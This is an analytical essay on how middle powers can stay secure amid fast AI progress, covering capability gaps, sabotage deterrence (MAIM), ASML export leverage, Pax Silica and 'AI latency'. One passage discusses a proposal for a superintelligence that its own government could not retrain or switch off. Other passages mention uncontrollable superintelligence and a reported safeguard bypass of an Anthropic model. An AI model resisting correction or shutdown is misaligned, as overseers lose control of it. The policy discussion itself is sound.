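The same lag in time can mean a small or a large gap in ability, depending on how fast the leader is improving. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, combines the results of many tests into one Capabilities Index. In September 2026, Epoch AI reported that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. If a country's best available model is eight months behind the leader's, the gap is

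14 × 8/12 ≈ 9 points

If progress doubles to 28 points a year and the lag stays at eight months, the gap becomes

28 × 8/12 ≈ 19 points

To keep the gap at nine points, the country would have to cut its lag to four months.

Faster AI progress helps a country with tasks that have a fixed standard. Suppose it needs a model 28 points better than its present one to automate its land registry. It would wait two years if models improved by 14 points a year, but only one year if they improved by 28. Faster progress brings good-enough models to offices and hospitals sooner, but it leaves the country further behind in cyber operations and military planning.

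Index points don't measure advantage directly. A nine-point gap might make no difference in translating documents but be decisive in searching for software flaws. The lag could also shrink or grow. Leicht's *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* (2025) put the leading open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, roughly half a year behind the best models in July 2025. He saw Chinese and open models catching up in overall performance, but American developers dominating the agent systems that were driving most of the progress.

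If AI progress accelerates, a follower can keep its lag constant only by speeding up too. It may manage this by renting the leader's models, copying published methods or spying. This will be much harder if the acceleration comes from models that the leading companies use internally and do not release.

### Could the leader pull away without limit?

An essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes a future in which American companies develop superintelligence and the United States produces 99 per cent of world output. The United States would reach that share by outgrowing every other country, without having to attack any of them.

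How long this would take depends on the difference in growth rates. Suppose the leader starts with a quarter of world output and the rest of the world grows at 3 per cent a year. To reach 99 per cent, the leader's output has to rise about 300-fold relative to everyone else's. That would take about 87 years if the leader grew at 10 per cent a year, about 24 years at 30 per cent, and less than nine years if its output doubled every year. No large economy has sustained growth of 30 per cent a year, so the scenario depends on AI and robots removing limits that have held in every earlier industrial revolution. The rest of the world would not become poorer. In the 24-year case its output would double, while its share of the total fell from 75 per cent to 1 per cent.

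Forethought also gives a reason why this might not happen. AI creates value only when combined with other things, such as factories, experts, physical labour and trusted brands, and most of these are outside the United States. Companies that produce a general-purpose technology often keep only a small part of the gains, and competition between several AI companies would hold prices down. On these assumptions, much of the benefit would go to other countries, as long as they could still buy access to the best models.

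Kapoor and colleagues doubt that the leader could move so quickly. They expect AI capabilities to keep improving fast, but think that how soon society feels the effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. For example, AI may find promising drugs much faster, but clinical trials will still take years unless regulators and researchers find better ways to test drugs. Narayanan and Kapoor had argued in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that in many areas the spread of AI lags decades behind its invention.

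If they are right, a short lag in models matters little to most of the economy. Suppose one country gets a new model eight months before another but takes ten years to put it to work in its hospitals. If the second country takes nine years, it finishes four months earlier. It gains more from better hospital management than from a better model. This is encouraging for middle powers, but a country that is worse than the leader at both building and adopting models will have both delays added together.

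The argument from institutions is strongest for large economies and weakest where a few people can adopt a new model without others' cooperation. An AI company can use a better model in its own research within days, and an intelligence agency can use one for cyberattacks just as quickly. Military equipment, like medicine, takes longer to improve. As Rendall and colleagues note, sceptics such as James Fearon and Paul Scharre stress that even brilliant ideas have to go through procurement and production. A middle power therefore has more reason to fear a sudden disadvantage in cyberspace than a sudden encounter with a vastly superior army. The 99 per cent scenario remains possible, but it requires the leader to rebuild much of its physical economy, and other governments would see that happening.

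### Four meanings of sufficient AI

"Sufficient AI capability" can mean at least four things, which call for different investments.

| Sufficient to | What the country can do | What it protects against | How to tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punish | Make a hostile act cost more than it gains | A deliberate attack or cut-off | The other government expects retaliation to work |
| Defend | Keep vital systems running under attack by stronger models | Cyberattacks and other hostile uses of AI | Testers with the best available model repeatedly fail to cause serious damage |
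| Replace lost access | Run essential services on models it controls | Withdrawal of foreign models | Services continue during a drill with foreign models switched off |
| Bargain | Offer or withhold something the leader needs | High prices, delays and inferior versions | It gets the same models as the leader's own companies, at the same time and on the same terms |

The ability to punish is closest to minimum deterrence and has a similar fixed standard. However, a cyber weapon is less durable than a warhead. It may rely on a software flaw that the other side could repair at any time, and demonstrating the weapon to make a threat believable also shows the other side what to repair. A country's AI models need not be the weapon, since it might punish by other means, such as sabotage or a halt to vital supplies.

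A country's defences have to keep up with the attacker. Passing a test in January is weak evidence that they would withstand an attack in June with a model released in May. The country would need to repeat the test with each major new model, and it might not have access to the strongest ones, especially if the leading companies keep them for internal use. Its defences could then pass the tests but fail against a stronger model.

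Replacing lost access is the easiest goal to define and check, because the country's own needs set the standard. A health service that needs a model to summarise records can test whether a domestic model does it well enough. During the American restrictions of June 2026, a country would have needed to cover about three weeks of lost access. A longer interruption would be harder, because rivals with access would keep improving, and businesses that compete abroad would suffer before hospitals did. AI latency, the standing ability to put a good-enough model into service quickly, is a form of this goal.

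Bargaining power may have little to do with the quality of a country's own models. The Netherlands can use its chipmaking machines as leverage, and Japan can use its chemicals and components. Forethought recommends that middle powers insist on the same commercial terms as American companies and comparable access for their armed forces, and advises them against trying to build their own frontier models. It also warns that their leverage will shrink as the United States moves further ahead. A country that bargains successfully this year may therefore be unable to do so in 2030.

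The kind of sufficiency that matters most depends partly on what the United States and China want. Leicht describes one future in which they treat AI as a military asset and share it only with trusted partners. Access would then depend on bargaining power, and a country without that power would need substitutes. In another future, they treat AI as a product to sell, like oil. A middle power would then mainly need income to pay for it, and near-frontier models might be available to any customer.

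Meeting one of the four standards does not guarantee meeting any of the others. A country could keep its hospitals running without foreign models and still be unable to stop a cyberattack. Another could have excellent terms with American suppliers but be unable to manage if Washington broke them. A government that says it wants "sufficient" or "sovereign" AI should therefore say what the AI has to be sufficient for, much as British planners had to say whether their nuclear force should be able to destroy five cities or 20.

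### Losing ground without an attack

Nuclear deterrence works against distinct acts, such as tanks crossing a border or missiles landing on a city. Both sides know when such an act has happened and usually who did it. The threatened government can say in advance what it will punish, and a potential attacker can avoid punishment by holding back.

Dependence on foreign AI may weaken a country even without such an act. A bank might move its customer service to an American model because it is cheaper, then a ministry might do the same, and after ten years neither would have the staff to change back. Each decision is voluntary and sensible by itself. The supplier can also exploit its position gradually. Leicht expects that a country treating AI as an economic resource would seldom cut off the supply and would instead adjust it subtly, as big oil producers have done. A price rise of 5 per cent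 or a two-month delay to a new model is far too small to justify serious retaliation, but 20 such steps could leave the customer much weaker.

A middle power could try to turn some of this into distinct acts. An agreement might guarantee that its companies receive each new model within 30 days of American companies. A missed deadline would be an obvious breach, and the country could respond in proportion. This can work for access, because somebody has to decide to withhold it, but not for unequal growth, because the leading country may simply be getting richer faster without acting against anyone.

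Nuclear weapons do little to help a country that is falling behind economically. A British government that threatened nuclear retaliation unless the United States or China slowed its growth would be trying to compel a change, and Sechser and Fuhrmann found no sign that nuclear weapons make such demands more successful. Hardly anyone would believe the threat either, because only Britain's economic standing would be at stake.

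Relative decline is not always dangerous. Britain and France have had much smaller economies than the United States throughout the nuclear age, and North Korea's economy is tiny. Forethought suggests that the citizens of a country left far behind could still be very rich and live in freedom, if the leading country could not or would not interfere. But Forethought advises middle powers that have nuclear weapons to keep a second-strike capability, mainly for leverage.

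But maintaining a second-strike capability costs money, and how much depends on what the adversary can afford. If an adversary's economy grows tenfold while Britain's stays the same size, the adversary can buy ten times as many interceptors and underwater drones with the same share of its income, and Britain would have to respond with the same submarine budget. A country that fell behind for long enough could lose its nuclear deterrent even if no adversary ever did anything the deterrent was meant to prevent.

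## What a middle power could threaten: sabotage, supply cut-offs and bargaining

A country that trails in AI might still be able to punish a leading country that harms it, or offer the leader something valuable enough to secure good treatment. Strategists have suggested that it could threaten to sabotage the leader's AI projects or withhold supplies the leader needs for its chips, or that it could trade its support for access to the best models.

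### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The best-known plan for deterrence by sabotage comes from *Superintelligence Strategy*, which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang published in 2025. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They argued that any great power would disable a rival's AI project before the rival could turn its lead into lasting dominance. Since each great power could do this to the others, none would dare to bid for dominance. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy.

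Threatened sabotage ranges from covert cyberattacks to physical attacks on data centres. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) name an "intelligence recursion" as the clearest trigger for sabotage. This means AI systems doing all the work of developing their successors, rather than assisting human researchers as they do today. A recursion might give one country weapons that could overcome nuclear deterrence. It might also produce a superintelligence that nobody could control, which would endanger that country's allies as well as its enemies.

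Hendrycks and Khoja expect the threat to work because AI projects are easy to disrupt. The largest data centres cost billions of dollars and give off so much heat that companies can't easily put them underground. Security at most AI companies is lax. Powerful states could also block the supply of the best AI chips for months or years. A country could fix these weaknesses, but doing so would slow its own AI development.

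Delaney breaks the argument into three steps, taking the United States as the leader. China must expect an American monopoly on superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. It must then do enough damage to American projects to delay them by at least six months. Finally, the United States must back down rather than risk a world war. He puts the chances at 70, 60 and 60 per cent, each assuming the earlier steps have happened, which gives about 25 per cent for all three.

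### Why sabotage has to be likely to succeed

A British submarine deters by being able to retaliate after an attack, whereas a saboteur under MAIM acts before the rival has attacked anyone. Hendrycks and Khoja accept this difference and compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. They argue that critics are wrong to judge MAIM by the standards of retaliation. A saboteur does not need weapons that survive a first strike, and the victim does not need to know who was responsible.

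However, prevention needs a much higher chance of success than retaliation does. Even a small chance of nuclear retaliation can deter, because the damage would far outweigh the prize. Sabotage mainly takes away the prize. Suppose superintelligence is worth 100 to the leader, an attempt costs 5, and the chance that sabotage stops it is p. The leader's expected gain from trying is

100 × (1 − p) − 5

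This stays positive until p reaches 95 per cent. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, made the same objection without the arithmetic. They argued that giving up a project leaves a government about as badly off as losing it to sabotage, so the government may as well go ahead.

The threat is stronger if sabotage would let another country win. If the United States would lose 100 from China reaching superintelligence first, its expected gain becomes 100 × (1 − p) − 100 × p − 5, and the threat of sabotage deters the attempt once p exceeds about 48 per cent. The British five-city standard of 1962 relied on the same kind of rivalry. But a German government might not want to use this leverage, because disabling an American project could put China ahead.

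Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't stop a determined rival. The rival would have to spend money on protection, and early, mild sabotage would show it which kinds of research other countries found most alarming. If it carried on regardless, those countries would know that it meant to dominate them. This is a reasonable case for using sabotage to slow a project down, but a weaker one for deterrence, since the rival still continues its project.

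### Could a middle power take part?

A country that threatens sabotage, like one with a small nuclear force, has to be able to do enough damage, make its threat believable, keep its means of attack intact until needed and get past the other side's defences. A middle power would have trouble with each of these.

A middle power could do only limited damage. The RAND political scientist Michael Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that even the United States and China could not hit hundreds of AI-related targets in each other's territory without using nuclear weapons. A middle power might delay one company's project, but the United States has several companies working at the frontier.

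American allies would find it especially hard to make their threats believable. Japan would be threatening the country that protects it from China and North Korea, and the United States could retaliate by withdrawing that protection. Britain and France have nuclear weapons to discourage a military response, but few would believe that either would risk nuclear war over a data centre, just as Gallois thought few would believe a nuclear threat over a colony.

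A middle power could be desperate enough to act anyway. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country with weak AI, such as Russia, might even prefer preventive war if it could neither disrupt its rivals' projects nor steal their models. Delaney also thinks Russia may have more reason than China to attack, because it can't otherwise compete. Germany and Canada can't otherwise compete either, but their governments might expect to live tolerably under American dominance. *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* calls this the "Vassal's Wager", in which a country allies itself with a superpower and hopes the superpower will respect its sovereignty after winning.

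A middle power may also lose the ability to sabotage a rival before it needs that ability, because a rival with more capable AI would probably find and repair the flaws in its own networks sooner. Mazarr adds that a country that reached superintelligence before anyone attacked it could prevent the attack. The middle power would therefore have to act early, when it was least sure that the danger was real.

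The leader could make sabotage harder by putting its data centres underground or spreading its AI training over many sites. Delaney points out that most computing is still concentrated and exposed, and that protecting it would take long enough for others to catch up. Hendrycks and Khoja want countries to agree not to protect their projects in ways that others would find threatening. Two superpowers might accept that bargain because each could still sabotage the other's projects, but a middle power without a frontier project has nothing similar to leave exposed in return.

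### Red lines, false alarms and escalation

Even between superpowers, MAIM lacks a clear line that a rival must not cross. Wildeford contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where everyone knows what a nuclear attack is, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* likewise finds that the plan does not yet meet the usual conditions for deterrence, which include a clearly communicated red line and a credible threat. Delaney suggests that the United States could add computing power and lengthen its training runs so gradually that no single step would seem to justify an attack.

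Hendrycks and Khoja answer that fully automated AI research can serve as a red line, and that vague lines can deter too. American generals have said that the United States might respond to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive, and no rival has used a cyberattack to take down the American power grid. French governments have been similarly vague about their vital interests. But a blackout or an invasion is obvious once it happens, whereas outsiders may not notice if an AI company goes from automating 90 per cent of its research to automating all of it. The power grid example is also weak evidence that vague threats deter, because rivals may have had other reasons not to attack it.

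Researchers also disagree about how much time a rival would have. David Abecassis of MIRI thinks a recursion could take only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections range from months to years, and that inspections would let countries agree on earlier lines with a wider margin of safety.

Jason Ross Arnold warns in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* that governments with poor intelligence might miss a real breakthrough or sabotage a harmless project. False alarms could easily outnumber real ones. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 projects are dangerous, and that an intelligence agency flags 90 per cent of those but also 5 per cent of the harmless ones. It would flag 18 dangerous projects and 49 harmless ones, so nearly three-quarters of its alarms would be false. A middle power with a smaller intelligence service would probably do worse unless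 it relied on information from the United States. That information would not help it against an American project.

Mazarr thinks these uncertainties would create a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", with each side watching the other almost to the point of paranoia. He argues that nuclear peace depended on neither side being able to gain from striking first, whereas MAIM requires both to be ready to do so. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the race to superintelligence creates this danger with or without MAIM, and that agreed steps of escalation would make it more manageable. They are right that fear of a rival's AI could start a war even without MAIM, but a public policy of attacking first could also make other governments readier to do the same.

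Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, while improving their intelligence gathering and their ability to withstand attacks. He expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, so that no single moment gives one country total dominance. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, are more open to deterrence. They list preventive war among the catastrophic risks of a race, but think that carefully designed deterrence might be one alternative to racing, alongside cooperation.

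### Withholding supplies: the case of ASML

Middle powers have a better chance of disrupting AI development by withholding exports. According to Brookings, American technology companies need the lithography machines, optics, measuring equipment, wafers, chemicals and memory chips that Europe, Japan and South Korea supply. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the circuits of the most advanced chips. Every leading processor that Nvidia, Apple and AMD sell depends on its equipment.

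The Economist's *Has China obtained the world's most important machine?* reported that ASML had built 340 EUV machines by July 2026, of which 26 were no longer in use. Only ASML can transport the machines, and it monitors them online, so it could enforce a cut-off.

The effect would be slow, however. Data centres that already had their chips would keep running. If ASML stopped selling new machines, chipmakers could continue to use the ones they had but would struggle to expand. Production would fall faster if ASML also stopped servicing machines and supplying parts. Suppose, for illustration, that 5 per cent of the remaining machines broke down each month and nobody could repair them. Chipmakers would lose about a quarter of their machines in six months and nearly half in a year, and the shortage would take longer still to reach data centres. A cut-off might therefore weaken a leader that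 expected to need several more years of chips, but it would probably come too late against one a few months from superintelligence.

A Dutch embargo against the United States would also affect other countries first. ASML's largest customer is the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, which makes chips for American companies. The Netherlands could hardly keep advanced chips from American companies without stopping ASML's sales to Taiwan, and the resulting shortage would affect European buyers too.

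ASML might not survive a long embargo. Less than 1 per cent of its 2025 revenue of more than 32 billion euros came from Europe (Casteels, 2026, *Why ASML's Semiconductor Monopoly Doesn't Give Europe Strategic Control*). A British prime minister deciding whether to retaliate after a nuclear attack would have little left to lose, but a Dutch prime minister would have to damage Europe's most valuable company while the Netherlands was still prosperous and at peace.

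### How far American law reaches

The Netherlands can't use ASML's monopoly freely, even if it accepts the losses. An ASML division in San Diego develops and builds the light source for the machines, and other important parts come from the United States, Japan, Taiwan and Germany. The American government can also use its Foreign Direct Product Rule to control goods made abroad that rely on American technology or software. It could respond to a Dutch embargo by stopping exports of the light source, which would prevent ASML from building new machines for anyone.

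The Dutch government has so far restricted ASML's exports mainly under American pressure. In 2019, after Prime Minister Mark Rutte visited the White House, the government withdrew the licence to export EUV machines to China. It added limits on some older machines in 2023. In April 2026, members of both parties in Congress introduced the MATCH Act, which would further restrict sales to China and stop ASML from servicing many machines already there. The act would give the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to adopt matching rules. If they refused, Washington would extend its own controls to any machine with even one American component. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that up to $9 billion of ASML's sales are at risk.

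The Dutch have responded with persuasion. In July Casteels noted that they had sent a trade delegation to lobby against the bill instead of applying pressure of their own. In November the foreign ministry called the bill's reach "unacceptable between partners" (Stanciuc, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, 2026). In December parliament wrote to American lawmakers while Prime Minister Rob Jetten sought support from other European governments (The Hague Insider, *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act*, 2026).

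Analysts disagree about how much leverage the Netherlands has over the United States in this dispute. Bond University's *Why Netherlands, not Washington or Beijing, may shape AI's future* argues that the United States does not control the most important lever in the contest with China, and that the Dutch have given up billions in sales to help an ally they assumed was reliable. Niclas Poitiers and Tillman Schenk, of the Brussels think tank Bruegel, also think American dependence on Dutch cooperation gives Europe leverage. Casteels replies that the dependence is unequal, because the Netherlands would find it much harder to replace American markets and components than the United States would to manage without Dutch consent. He adds that export controls remain a national power within the EU, so Washington can deal with one government at a time.

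Both sides have a point. Congress would not need to threaten the Dutch if their cooperation were worthless. But that cooperation gives the Dutch influence over American policy towards China, not the ability to punish the United States. They could obstruct that policy by continuing to sell to China, which earns them money, whereas punishing the United States would require them to stop selling to their best customers.

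China can retaliate too. In September 2025 the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in the Netherlands, to prevent it from moving operations to China. Beijing blocked Nexperia's exports from China, which severely disrupted European and Japanese carmakers. The most advanced product in a supply chain is not always the best one to withhold. Carmakers need new chips for every car they build, so a chip shortage affects them much sooner than losing access to new lithography machines affects a chip factory.

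### Bottlenecks and substitutes

Leicht argues that middle powers should build their whole AI strategy on such bottlenecks, because progress will depend more on whatever remains scarce as AI makes intelligence cheaper. He says a middle power should find an industry that better AI models depend on to have effects in the real world, then make it as competitive as possible. He suggests chip supplies for the Netherlands and Taiwan, industrial data for Israel and Singapore, robotics for South Korea and Japan, and manufacturing for Germany and Japan. Each country would buy AI models from abroad and keep only enough computing power at home to run its most important services.

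He thinks this would also bring strategic leverage, because AI makes factories and armies more effective but still needs them. Suppose the United States has industrial capacity of 100 and AI that triples its value, while China has capacity of 150 and AI that multiplies it by 2.5. China leads by 375 to 300. If allies add capacity of 50 to the American side, and American AI triples that too, the United States leads by 450 to 375. Without those allies, American AI would have to multiply capacity by 3.75 to match China. A leader in a close race would have good reason to offer such allies access to models and military protection in return for their support.

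The main objection is that AI will help the leaders build these industries themselves. Leicht replies that countries have long gained by specialising, even when a partner could do everything better, and that two superpowers absorbed in an AI race may lack the resources to replace every supplier. This is a good argument that middle powers will still have something to sell, but a weaker one that they will have leverage, which depends on how much their customers would suffer without them. A customer may buy from the cheapest supplier for decades even though it knows it could manage without that supplier.

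China's effort to replace ASML shows how fast a monopoly can weaken. The Economist cites a Reuters report that former ASML engineers in China completed a prototype EUV machine in early 2025, but that it had produced no working chips by that December. The Chinese government wants it to do so by 2028, though most industry experts expect a fully functional machine to take up to a decade. Chinese manufacturers have also learned to make fairly advanced chips by using older machines several times on the same layer, with more errors and at higher cost. Roger Dassen, ASML's finance chief, told reporters that further limits on sales would only make Chinese rivals develop their own tools faster. He has a commercial interest in saying so, but such limits do give Chinese firms an incentive to build their own tools.

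A threat to cut off supplies can push the customer to develop a substitute even before the supplier acts on it. Once the customer has a good substitute, the supplier loses its leverage, whereas a nuclear state can respond to missile defences with decoys. Leicht accepts that the terms on offer will get worse as AI becomes more important, and urges governments to negotiate early. He points out that if AI progress disappoints, they will at least have stronger industries.

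Several countries could share the cost of a cut-off. *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* proposes a treaty that would take effect once its members accounted for at least 20 per cent of both world GDP and world population. Members would respond jointly to dangerous AI research, first with export controls, then with sanctions and finally with complete economic isolation. In extreme cases they could also claim a right of self-defence. Even isolation might fail, according to the paper, if a superpower believed it was close to total victory. Members would also have to stay united while Washington or Beijing offered each of them a separate deal.

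### Bargaining with a leader that needs allies

Forethought starts from a more cooperative relationship, expecting the United States to need help to stay ahead of China. It wants middle powers to give that help in exchange for continued access to the best AI. They could host data centres for American companies, invest in those companies and adopt their models widely, so that cutting off foreign customers would be expensive. It also wants them to make it believable that they would sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China if Washington refused them access.

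Some of this leverage falls on American AI companies, which already want foreign customers, rather than on the American government, which was behind the suspension of June 2026. Casteels writes that the government lifted the restrictions after negotiations with Anthropic. Widespread adoption of Anthropic's models would make another suspension more expensive for the company, but also more harmful to the countries that relied on them.

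A middle power that turned to China and sold it its best equipment would also take a risk, since it might lose American protection and have no better guarantee of access to Chinese models. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) warns that siding with either superpower does not ensure access to the best models in a crisis. The threat to turn to China is most useful if the American and Chinese governments want the same supplier and neither is sure of keeping it.

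Forethought also suggests putting kill switches in American data centres. Allies would agree to keep supplying chips, the United States would agree to keep sharing its AI, and the allies could destroy the data centres if Washington broke the agreement. This would protect the allies if the United States developed superintelligence and no longer needed its suppliers. But Washington would have to give foreign governments power over its most valuable infrastructure. The superpowers accepted a comparable vulnerability when they limited missile defences in 1972, but each got the same concession from the other. Middle powers would have to offer something the United States wanted just as much.

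If middle powers can't stay strong enough to protect themselves, Forethought wants them to use their remaining leverage to shape superintelligence so that the leading country's AI would refuse to help it attack other countries or take away their sovereignty. The United States could still grow as rich as it liked, and would give up only the option of using its AI this way, which it may not want to do anyway.

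Such a limit would be hard to make permanent. Forethought admits that the United States would have to be unable to retrain the AI, switch it off or build a stronger one without the limit, which might mean giving AI lasting military and political power. Other countries could not verify this by inspecting a single training run, and Forethought compares the task to predicting who would win a civil war. More modest demands are easier to imagine, such as letting allies see the rules that govern AI systems in the American government, or designing military AI to obey international law. A later administration could reverse these measures, but only deliberately, and allies might notice.

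### The terms of Pax Silica

The United States has already begun to organise its suppliers through Pax Silica, which it launched in December 2025 to coordinate allied supplies of minerals, chips, computing power and AI models. By September 2026 the group had 24 signatories, including Japan, South Korea and the EU. Brookings sees benefits in it, especially protection against Chinese economic pressure.

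Pax Silica's members did not join as a bloc that could bargain over the terms. Japan and South Korea signed before the EU, which joined in late June 2026 after France initially objected. In August, Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter to the 35 signatories of a related American statement on AI. The draft described joining Pax Silica as a commitment that countries could not combine with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". It does not name China, but its immediate target seems to have been a Chinese-led AI organisation. Brookings warns that the wording could also cover a group that middle powers set up for themselves. Reuters could not establish whether the State Department would send the letter, so it is evidence of American thinking rather than settled policy.

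Membership has given little protection so far. It did not spare Japan and South Korea from the June suspension, and the Netherlands, which joined that month, was still pleading with Congress over the MATCH Act in December. Members may have gained less visible benefits, such as early consultation or exemptions from other rules, but not assured access or freedom from American export controls.

Brookings advises middle powers not to use their supplies to apply pressure, because that would invite a confrontation in which Washington could put conditions on advanced chips, tighten cloud contracts or threaten to weaken its military support. Brookings would prefer them to make their importance to American industry more visible and leave Washington to draw the conclusion. This is safer than an open threat, but it works only if the American government notices and cares.

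### Deterrent or economic pressure?

Of these options, the kill switch is the closest to a minimum deterrent. It would punish a distinct act, the withdrawal of access, and the damage it did would not depend on the quality of the allies' own AI. But the leader would have to consent to it, whereas Britain, France and China did not need Soviet consent to build their nuclear forces. Sabotage needs no consent, but it resembles a preventive attack more than a threat to retaliate, and a middle power would need a very high chance of success to deter a leader.

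Withholding chips or equipment is ordinary economic coercion, which hurts both sides, works slowly and gives the target a reason to find new suppliers. Trading support for access is ordinary bargaining, in which either side can walk away. Neither gives a country a fixed level of strength that would be enough whatever the leader does next.

Economic pressure has one advantage over a nuclear deterrent, in that governments can use it in small amounts. If Washington delayed a new model by two months, the Dutch government could delay export licences for two months in return. Doing so would hurt the Netherlands, but nobody would doubt that its government could do it.

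## Good-enough models: the ability to defend and to replace lost access

A country that can't stop a foreign government from cutting off its access to AI models can reduce the harm. To do so, it needs substitutes that can run essential services and defences that hold against attackers who still have better models.

These preparations help even when no threat could have prevented the loss of access. In June 2026, the American government cut off access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), officials cited national security and apparently believed that someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The government does not seem to have been trying to put pressure on its allies. Europe lost access as a side effect, and a threat of retaliation can do little to deter a decision made for unrelated reasons.

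### The AI latency proposal

A month before that cut-off, *How Nuclear Deterrence Can Inform Europe's AI Strategy* (Ward-Jackson and McBride, 2026) proposed that Europe aim for "AI latency". Europe would keep the people, data and computers it needs to put a good-enough model into service quickly if it lost access to the best ones, but it would not try to build a frontier model in peacetime.

They present this as a middle course between full sovereignty and adopting foreign AI as fast as possible. Full sovereignty would mean replacing the whole chain of foreign technology that Europe's digital services rely on. They cite an estimate that this would take $300 billion and ten years of sustained investment. The economist Luis Garicano recommends fast adoption, which they think makes economic sense but leaves Europe with no fallback in a crisis.

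Ward-Jackson and McBride would start with a group of willing countries instead of waiting for all of Europe to agree. Each would need a national body that can build and adapt open-weight models. France could use the AI company Mistral, Germany its Sovereign Tech Agency, and Britain an enlarged version of its AI Security Institute. The strategy then has five elements:

1. a permanent programme to adapt leading open-weight models, partly through distillation, which means training one model to imitate a more capable one;
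2. shared computing power and high-quality datasets on European soil;
3. engineers who understand every stage of building and running a model;
4. government departments that buy some open-source systems and routinely practise switching between suppliers;
5. an agreed trigger for putting all this to use.

Their example for the first element is Singapore's SEA-LION programme, which has built useful models on top of the American Llama and the Chinese Qwen.

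Ward-Jackson and McBride want an equivalent of NATO's Article 5, under which members treat an attack on one as an attack on all. The trigger might be a sudden export restriction or an interruption that affects critical sectors. Once the group agreed that a crisis had begun, it would expand its existing programmes or even build a full-scale general-purpose model.

Under such a trigger, governments might have disagreed about whether the June cut-off was a crisis, because Anthropic's other models and those of its American competitors still worked. Access returned after 19 days, possibly before the group would have reached a decision. It would be safer to let each government switch to a stored model on its own, and to require a joint decision only for expensive steps such as training a new model.

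The $300 billion in the cost argument would pay for an entire digital infrastructure. That is a good reason not to replace every American product, but it doesn't show that Europe can't afford to train its own model, as Mistral already does. Ward-Jackson and McBride give no price for latency, but they argue that the spending would be useful even without a crisis, because the engineers who adapt models for one would also help European companies use AI in normal times.

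### Nuclear latency and deployed weapons

A country has nuclear latency if it has no nuclear weapons but could build them fairly quickly. Japan is the clearest example. It has a large civilian nuclear industry, a significant stock of separated plutonium and the industrial means to turn it into weapons, but it has remained formally non-nuclear. South Korea has debated acquiring a similar capacity.

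Latency deters much less reliably than even a small deployed force. A British submarine on patrol can retaliate on the day of an attack. Japan would first have to build warheads, fit them to missiles and find a way to protect the missiles. Its nuclear plants are large and in known locations, so an enemy could destroy them before the first weapon was ready. An enemy that saw Japan start to build would also have a reason to attack quickly, much as the Soviet Union threatened China's nuclear installations in 1969.

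Latency is more useful against dangers that develop slowly. If Japan's doubts about American protection grew over several years, it might have time to build a deterrent. The possibility that Japan would do so also gives the United States a reason to keep its promises, since it would prefer Japan not to have nuclear weapons.

AI latency as Ward-Jackson and McBride describe it combines the ability to run an existing open-weight model with the very different ability to train a new one after a crisis begins. A ministry that has installed and tested an open-weight model on its own servers can switch to it within hours, so the first ability is closer to a deployed weapon than to a latent one. Training a new model would take months and many chips, too long to help a hospital that lost its AI system the night before. A government that can afford only one of the two should start with the installed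 model.

In the nuclear comparison, Japan already holds its plutonium, but Europe's AI computers rely on American chips. A new export ban would not stop installed chips from working, but Europe would struggle to replace broken ones or to buy the extra chips needed to train a new model.

### If American models disappeared overnight

The June order reached Anthropic at 5.21 pm in Washington, or 11.21 pm in Brussels. The shock was mild for most users because they could go back to Opus 4.8, which according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) had been Anthropic's flagship until Fable 5 arrived that month.

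A harder case would be an order that stopped every American company from supplying AI models to one European government. Anything that sent requests to an American model would stop working, but payroll systems, databases and email would otherwise keep running. The times in this table are rough guesses.

| Use of AI | On the first morning | Replacement | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising and translating documents | Staff do it by hand | A small open-weight model | Hours if installed, otherwise weeks |
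| Answering questions from the public | Telephone queues grow | A small or medium open-weight model | Days to weeks |
| Writing and repairing software | Programmers work more slowly | A large open-weight model | Days to weeks |
| Searching government networks for flaws | Searches stop | The best open-weight model for cyber work | Days, with weaker results |
| AI features inside purchased software | The features fail | Whatever the supplier can install | Weeks to months |

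The case in the last row may cause the most trouble, because a ministry may not know which of its suppliers use American models. A drill with those models switched off would be a cheap way to find out.

The simpler tasks need little computing power. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the best models from a year or less before. An office could therefore summarise records on a single good desktop computer about as well as the leading companies' models could the previous year.

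The largest open-weight models need much more. Moonshot, a Chinese company, announced Kimi K3 in July 2026 and promised to release its weights that month. According to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026), the model has 2.8 trillion parameters, almost twice as many as its Chinese rival DeepSeek V4. Compressed to half a byte per parameter, as is common, it fills 1.4 terabytes of memory. A server with eight 288-gigabyte chips has 2.3 terabytes, enough for one copy of the model and the requests it is processing.

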